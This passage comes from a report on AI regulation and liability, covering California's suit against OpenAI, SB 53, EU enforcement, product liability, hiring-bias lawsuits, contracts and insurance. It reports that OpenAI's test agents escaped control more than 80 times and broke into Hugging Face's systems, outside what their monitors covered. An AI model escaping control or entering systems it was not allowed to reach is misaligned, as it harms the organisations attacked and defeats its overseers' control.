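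According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company published only six cases in September, although the two counts may define losing control differently. Only the underlying records would show whether the 80 included events as serious as the Hugging Face attack or were mostly minor escapes that ended within seconds.

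Unlike SB 53, these older laws do not require a "critical safety incident", and California's officials had concluded that this was not one. They can also lead to far larger penalties. The maximum under Section 17200 is $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading statement, or each person it reached, as a violation. If a court counted 400,000 misled customers at the full rate, the penalty would be $1 billion. Courts usually set much lower rates, but in 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, under this law and a similar one on false advertising.

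The claim about misleading statements looks like the stronger of the two. OpenAI has reported that its monitors did not cover the tests that led to the break-in and that early signals should have prompted a response. The state can compare those admissions with the company's earlier assurances. OpenAI can reply that its assurances were general, that customers did not rely on them when choosing a chatbot, or that they were true of its released products.

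The nuisance claim is legally riskier. Because the agents entered the systems of particular organisations, OpenAI can argue that those organisations should bring their own claims. Bonta argues that testing of this kind endangers any computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself. Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. Paint companies paid $305 million to settle the Californian case, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance verdict against an opioid maker. If the claim succeeds, the court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models and punish it for contempt if it did not, which could be more useful than a fine.

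OpenAI's public defence so far, given to Fortune in September, is that it is "confident" in its compliance with SB 53 and invests heavily in evaluating new risks. Even if that is right, it does not answer a claim under nuisance or consumer law. OpenAI's better argument is probably that it has already done much of what a court might order by pausing training, extending its monitoring and adopting the 30-minute rule. The state will answer that OpenAI can reverse voluntary changes whenever they become expensive.

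Alabama has also issued a subpoena. A company that withholds records from one state can therefore expect questions from others, and what it tells one attorney general may reach the rest.

### The Midas Project's allegation

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that describes itself as a watchdog of AI companies, accused OpenAI in September of violating SB 53 at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The nonprofit cannot sue over the alleged violations.

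The argument is that three OpenAI releases each violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. The company promised in it to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to place the model in one of three tiers for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing tiers for any of them.

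OpenAI replied that its separate Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its safety work, and that the May framework explains how this work fits the legal requirements. OpenAI did test the new models under the Preparedness Framework, and it gave Astra the highest rating for hacking. For that category, the dispute may depend on whether a test under one document satisfies a promise in the other. OpenAI's position is much weaker on loss of control, the risk that the summer's incidents made most urgent. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of that risk.

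If Bonta took up the allegation and won, the penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. It would be $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation, or $12 million if each of the four missing tiers counted separately for every release. The lawsuit already makes a similar accusation, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and the state could try to invoke SB 53 through Section 17200's ban on unlawful practices.

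OpenAI could have avoided the whole argument by promising less in May, and other developers' lawyers will have noticed.

### Federal measures

The United States has no federal counterpart to SB 53 or the AI Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against companies that make deceptive claims about AI. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots that children use. It used its power to study an industry, which does not require suspicion of wrongdoing. Such a study can lead to lawsuits. However, the FTC generally cannot impose a civil penalty for a company's first deceptive claim, so California can punish the same claim more heavily.

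The US federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements for the most capable models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers give the government early access to new models, and a plan for self-regulation followed in the autumn. Self-regulation can work if members have something to lose. The body that regulates American stockbrokers can bar them from the trade, whereas an AI company expelled from a voluntary scheme could keep selling its models unless customers or insurers insisted on membership.

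In June the same government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, without needing an AI statute. Developers therefore face few written federal duties and an occasional drastic order, with little guidance on how to avoid one.

Bills in Congress would change this. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced one on 24 September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the bill's maximum penalty as $250,000 per violation per day. A daily penalty suits reporting duties because it grows while the company stays silent. If a law of this kind had required OpenAI to warn Australia at once about the Medicare breach, 84 days of silence could have cost it $21 million. Under a flat cap of $1 million, the maximum penalty is the same after 84 days as after two.

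Other federal efforts have targeted state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, so the order did not repeal any. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, helped by voters' concerns about AI, according to Financial Times reporting that Uuk summarises. That probably makes Congress less likely to override state laws unless it also passes strong federal rules.

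### Do the penalties deter?

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if that saves more than the penalty it expects to pay. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine:

expected penalty = *p* × *F*

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $128,000 a minute. The table compares several maximum penalties with that rate.

| Penalty | Maximum | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
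|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| Schatz–Warner bill, 84 days | $21 million | Under 3 hours |
| EU AI Act, 3% of a year's revenue at this rate | About $2 billion | 11 days |

If a single violation has a one-in-ten chance of being detected, the expected penalty is at most $100,000 under SB 53 and about $200 million at the EU's maximum.

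Safety work can cost more than the fine for skipping it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. At that rate, a developer that spends $1 billion on computing for such work would save $200 million by skipping monitoring it had promised in its published framework. A $1 million fine, even if it were certain, would be half a percent of that saving. The EU's maximum fine would deter the developer if the chance of detection were at least one in ten, but regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the likely fine were a tenth of the maximum, detection would have to be almost certain to deter the developer.

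The EU figure is also accurate only if revenue is steady, because the cap is based on the previous financial year. If revenue has risen tenfold in a year, 3% of the previous year's revenue is only 0.3% of the current year's.

The same calculation gives a different result for small suppliers. Our software company faces a cap of €60,000 on a turnover of €2 million. If proper bias tests cost €20,000, the fine deters the company from skipping them only if the chance of detection is above one in three. A new authority with hundreds of suppliers to watch would find that rate hard to achieve. An order to take the tool off the market, however, would threaten the company's whole business. If the order cost it €2 million, even a one-in-50 chance of receiving one would outweigh the savings from skipping the tests.

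The calculation leaves out several costs that can be larger than any fine. Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties, but losing its permits helped to end the business. A lawsuit forces a company to hand over internal messages, occupies its senior staff and worries its customers. Many engineers and managers would also follow a safety rule without any threat. Still, the calculation suggests that the capped American fines work mainly by drawing publicity, and that raising the chance of detection would achieve more than a modest rise in the fine. Doubling the chance of detection raises the expected penalty as much as doubling the fine does, and detection also lets someone stop the harm.

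### Are the regulators strong enough?

The most common criticism of the EU's system is that it relies on what companies choose to disclose. Three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argued in a November open letter described by Uuk that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

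All product regulation relies to some extent on declarations, because no authority can test every product. The EU can fine an AI developer for a false answer, and its whistleblower channel lets staff contradict one. But a toaster's maker gains little by hiding how the toaster behaves in the factory, and an inspector can buy the same toaster in a shop, whereas the AI Office cannot buy an unreleased model. For unreleased models, the critics are right that a declaration is worth little without a way to check it, and California's experience with its subpoenas suggests that formal demands do not always solve this problem.

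Verification takes people. The published figures for the AI Office's staff differ because they count different teams:

- Agence Europe reported, before the new powers took effect, that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.
- Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 in the unit that evaluates models.
- Politis reports 71 across two units, one for regulation and compliance and the other for the risks of advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

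With those extra posts, the two units would have about 111 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The shortage is less severe for evaluating models with systemic risk, because few companies develop them and the office can appoint outside experts to do the evaluations. It also has a scientific panel of 60 independent specialists. But reading the answers of more than 30 companies, questioning two of them about a series of incidents and preparing for a court challenge would keep 71 people busy. If each investigation occupied ten of them for a year, running seven at once would leave almost no one for other work.

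In the United States, companies complain mainly that states impose conflicting rules. Reporting deadlines differ, for example, and only Illinois will require an audit. So far this is a real but modest burden for companies of this size. A developer that meets the shortest deadline meets them all, and an audit for Illinois does not break any Californian rule. The three laws overlap heavily because New York's drew on California's. California can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. The complaint would be much stronger if one state required something that another prohibited, or if 30 states each demanded a different audit.

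Differences between states also have a benefit. California's attorney general acted on the Hugging Face incident while federal agencies were publishing voluntary advice. If a single federal agency had been the only enforcer, its decision not to act would have meant no enforcement.

Regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it, is a risk in both systems. Large developers help draft codes, write the frameworks that bind them and supply most of the technical knowledge. When OpenAI asks for a stricter SB 53, a critic can suspect that it wants rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. This is less plausible because California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so small competitors would be exempt from them.

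Capture through dependence on the companies is harder to rule out. An AI Office that learns about models mainly through friendly dialogues may avoid disputes that would end those talks, and its specialists may hope to work for the companies they supervise. Publishing more would help. The Commission has not named the companies that received its letters in August, so outsiders cannot tell which ones answered or whether the Commission treated a large American developer more gently than a small European one.

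## Liability and contracts: who pays for harm

Fines go to the state, so an applicant who lost an interview because of the parental-leave fault has to bring a claim to be compensated. Under the law of negligence, a company pays if its failure to take reasonable care harmed someone. Under no-fault product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product, however careful it was. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work.

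In a negligence claim, the injured person usually has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm. In a product liability claim, they have to prove a defect rather than carelessness, and that the defect caused the harm.

AI makes causation hard to prove. Without the nine-point fault, an applicant who scored 65 would have passed the cut-off of 70 and had an interview, but one who scored 55 would still have been rejected. Few applicants know their score, and the developer may have retired the model version that produced it. Even an applicant who wrongly missed an interview probably would not have got the job, since an employer that interviews ten people for each vacancy gives each of them roughly a 10% chance. French courts can award compensation for the lost chance itself, while German courts generally do not.

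### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes claims easier for people who suffer physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of personal data. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive, which does not mention software, still covers older products.

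Suppose a supplier sells alarm software to a hospital, and the software is built on a developer's model. After an update, the software misses an emergency and a patient suffers brain damage. Under the Directive, software is a product whether it runs on the hospital's computers or in the cloud. The supplier is its manufacturer, and the developer can be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component.

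The developer and the supplier are jointly liable, so the patient can claim the full amount from either company. If the damages are €1 million and the supplier is bankrupt, the developer may have to pay all of it. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the supplier's design or instructions. The hospital only used the product, so it is not liable under the Directive, though it may be liable for negligence.

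A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. That defence fails if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The Directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, and a manufacturer is not liable because a customer failed to install one.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer, much as a deployer can become a supplier under the AI Act. A hospital that retrained the alarm software on its own patients' data could be liable in this way, unless it proved that the harm came from a part it had not changed. An AI system's continued learning can also amount to a substantial modification. Any substantial modification starts a new ten-year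 period in which injured people can claim.

The rules on evidence may matter most for AI. Once the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence. The supplier may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in an understandable form. The court protects the supplier's trade secrets during this process. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

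The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. A missing logging function can count as such a breach, so a supplier that doesn't provide all the logging the AI Act requires may lose a case it could have won. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works. The supplier can rebut all these presumptions.

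The Directive does not define "likely" or "excessive difficulties", so courts in different countries may apply them differently. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. National laws already differ in other ways. A post by the law firm Covington (2025), updated in August 2026, found that only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws by then. Germany, among others, planned to keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time, while Finland's draft left it out. This defence could matter for AI, because a developer may argue that no known test would have revealed a particular behaviour.

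### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive does not impose liability for discrimination or purely financial loss, so the applicants in the hiring example have to rely on other law. EU equality law makes claims against employers easier, because once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But applicants who want compensation from the software company will often have to prove that it was at fault.

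The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 was meant for claims of this kind. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, in some cases before the injured person had sued. It would also have let courts presume that a company's fault caused the AI system's output or its failure to produce one, which would have made it easier for the applicants to link a skipped bias test to their low score. They would still have had to prove that the software company was at fault, for example because the test was required, and that they lost a job because of the score.

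The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new one. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants it to cover testing and development. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. That reply answers the demand for safety rules better than the demand for compensation, because the AI Act does not give injured people a right to damages.

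### American lawsuits

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's hiring software. In 2023 he sued Workday, the supplier, rather than the employers. American discrimination law covers employers and their agents, and in 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law supported this argument, and the judge allowed it partly to avoid loopholes in liability.

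In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim against Workday as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company in June 2026. The law firm Duane Morris notes that this was not a final ruling on the merits.

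On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to reject wider groups alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

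That comparison proves little, because most applications fail everywhere. A better test is whether older applicants failed more often where the feature was on. Nobody can yet run that test on the evidence in the case, because Workday says the data the applicants obtained do not include age. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the applicants would have to sue one by one, and few would do that over a single rejected application.

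*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had used Character's chatbots heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims continue. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to rule that its output was protected speech. She also let Garcia pursue Google for allegedly supplying a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce an appeal ruling that binds other courts.

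In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege negligence and defective design. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death, saying that the chatbot had repeatedly urged the boy to seek help and that he had broken the company's terms of use. A court has to decide whether a teenager's breach of those terms was misuse that OpenAI could not reasonably have foreseen, or something the design should have allowed for.

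OpenAI also relied on foreseeability in a Florida case, telling the court that it could not have known what the gunman in the 2025 Florida State University shooting was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes five new private suits against the company in one week of October, alongside eight from state attorneys general.

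### Who answers for an agent

Companies have occasionally tried to blame the AI. After its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a refund, Air Canada suggested in 2024 that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$800.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, similarly bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that they did not cause it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. The three companies in the hiring example can therefore still blame one another, but not the software. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a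 defence to discrimination claims.

Neither law settles who pays when an agent does something nobody authorised. The law firm HSF Kramer points out that an AI agent is not a legal person, so liability must fall on the people or organisations around it. Hugging Face could bring an ordinary negligence claim over OpenAI's break-in. OpenAI's published view that early signals should have led to an earlier response would support the claim. The Product Liability Directive would not help Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it and manufacturers are not liable for products they never put on the market or into service.

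Vicarious liability could spare victims from having to prove that a company was careless. If an employee breaks into another company's files while doing their job, the employer may have to pay even if it did not know. HSF Kramer considers it untested whether the same applies to an AI agent. A company that uses an agent benefits from its speed and can insure against its mistakes, which is a good reason to make the company pay. But vicarious liability normally depends on the employee having committed a legal wrong, which software cannot do. To apply it to AI agents, courts would have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been liable.

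They would also have to decide which company counts as the agent's employer. If the CV tool were an agent that used a recruiter's saved password to read a background-checking firm's private files, the hiring company would have given it the task, the supplier would have chosen its permissions and the developer would have trained it. Making the hiring company pay first would be simplest for the victim, who may know only whose agent it was. But a small company has little control over how an agent behaves, so this would be fair only if the company could recover the money from the supplier and the developer.

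### How contracts move the loss

Contracts between the companies largely determine whether they can recover money from one another, but they cannot take away an injured person's rights. The Product Liability Directive expressly forbids contract terms that limit liability towards that person, and applicants never agreed to the software company's contract.

A usage policy lists what customers may not do. OpenAI's October 2025 policy, for example, forbids them to automate high-stakes employment decisions without human review. If a recruiter approves rankings of job applicants without reading them, the developer can argue that the software company or the employer broke the policy, and refuse to contribute to any compensation.

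A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other. In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic set the cap at roughly the fees paid over the previous 12 months. The contract-data company TermScout found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability while only 38% capped the customer's, according to a 2025 analysis published by Stanford's CodeX centre. Large customers can often negotiate better terms, but a twelve-person software company usually cannot. In many European countries a cap does not protect a company that caused the loss deliberately or through gross negligence.

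An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other party. Large developers commonly offer one for copyright claims, which helps a customer whose AI-generated advertisement resembles someone's photograph but would not cover a discrimination claim. Customers often have to indemnify the developer against claims arising from their use of the model. Contracts for agents can also place losses on the customer. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves a client to bear losses caused by the client's own AI agent.

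Audit rights and incident-notice clauses can reduce the loss itself. An audit right lets the employer inspect the supplier's bias tests and logs, which it may need to defend itself in court. A notice clause might require the supplier to warn employers within 24 hours of confirming a fault. Finding the parental-leave fault and warning employers a week earlier would have spared about 4,700 people. A supplier that hides a known fault also risks losing its liability cap.

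The Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer agree not to try to recover compensation from a small software company that supplies it with a component. Our software company does not benefit, because it builds a large developer's component into its own product.

### Insurance

A company can also pay an insurer to take on the loss, but some insurers are withdrawing from AI risks. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that covers any use of AI and applies to several kinds of professional and management policies. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use its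 exclusions.

Insurers worry mainly about many customers suffering the same fault at once. Suppose an insurer covers 500 employers for €1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a full claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about five a year and will very rarely see more than 12. If all 500 use a tool built on the same model, there may be no claims for decades and then 500 in one year. The average cost is still €5 million a year, but the insurer needs €500 million available for the year when all 500 employers claim.

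Some insurers offer specialist cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-up Armilla began offering cover for AI errors through Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025. An employer with an ordinary policy should check it for AI exclusions before buying a hiring tool. Otherwise, the employer may not find out that AI claims are excluded until it makes one.

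### A €5 million claim

Suppose one of the 500 employers is a German supermarket chain that received 50,000 applications during the three weeks of the parental-leave fault. At the usual rate of 2%, 1,000 applications mentioned parental leave. German law allows applicants up to three months' pay for the indignity of discrimination, even if they would not have got the job otherwise. If all 1,000 applicants win €5,000 each, the chain owes €5 million.

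The chain's contract with the software company caps the software company's liability at €500,000. The developer's contract with the software company caps the developer's liability at €60,000, the amount the software company paid to use the model over the previous year. The table assumes that each company can prove the other broke the contract, and it leaves out legal costs. The software company has €300,000 to spare, so it can pay the capped claim only if it can borrow the rest.

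| Arrangement | Employer pays | Supplier pays | Developer pays | Insurers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped contracts, no insurance | €4.5 million | €440,000 | €60,000 | Nothing |
| Capped contracts, employer insured for €3 million | €1.5 million | €440,000 | €60,000 | €3 million |
| Supplier promises an unlimited indemnity and has €2 million of insurance | €2.64 million | €300,000 | €60,000 | €2 million |

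The developer pays 1.2% of the loss in every row, even if its update caused the whole fault. In practice it would probably pay nothing, because standard terms rarely include a promise that a model will score parents fairly. Removing the cap on the supplier's liability saves the chain less than one might expect, because the supplier runs out of money. A chain that negotiates for an unlimited indemnity should therefore also require the supplier to carry insurance that covers AI.

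The applicants get their €5 million in each case, provided the chain can pay. If they could sue the software company directly, as Mobley is trying to do with Workday, the liability cap in the company's contract with the chain would not limit their claim. The software company would then need a separate indemnity from the chain to recover what it paid.

In practice, far fewer than 1,000 people would claim. German law generally gives rejected applicants two months to claim, and most would not know by then that anything had gone wrong.

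### When liability is enough

The economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits can make a company take care because it may have to pay for harm afterwards, and safety rules can do so by requiring precautions beforehand. Shavell argued that the better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it is likely to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

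Differences in knowledge are usually a reason to prefer liability to regulation. A software company knows more than any official about what its tool does and what a bias test costs, so if it expects to pay for harm, it can choose sensible precautions itself. A regulator, knowing less, may require an expensive test that finds nothing. Liability has less of this advantage for AI than for many products, because a supplier often knows little about the model it builds on.

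Liability is also often cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after harm occurs, while regulation imposes costs on every supplier, including careful ones. But if a claim worth €5,000 costs €4,000 to bring, few people will sue unless they can do so as a group.

The other two considerations favour regulation. The parental-leave fault caused 14,000 people €5,000 of harm each, or €70 million in total. If only one in 100 claims, the companies pay €700,000, which is less than the €2 million it would have cost to prevent the fault. A court could in theory multiply each award by 100 to make up for the missing claims, but European courts rarely award such damages. The software company has only €300,000 to lose, so it could not pay them and has little more reason to prevent €70 million of harm than to prevent €300,000.

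Even the largest developers cannot pay for harm that is large enough. A company worth a trillion dollars can pay for a break-in at Hugging Face, but not for a pandemic that someone started with its model's help. Compulsory insurance would raise the amount available for compensation and give insurers a reason to check developers' precautions, though insurers are unlikely to offer unlimited cover for a catastrophe.

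Shavell's argument therefore supports safety rules for hiring tools, whose victims rarely know what happened, and for models that could cause more harm than anyone could pay for. Liability is more useful for the patient whose alarm failed, because the patient knows about the injury and can identify the supplier. Shavell favoured combining rules with liability, because regulators miss risks that companies know about and some companies escape lawsuits. This works only if following the rules does not automatically protect a company from paying. Under the Product Liability Directive, the alarm's supplier could meet every requirement of the AI Act and still owe the patient damages, unless it proved that complying with the law made the alarm defective.
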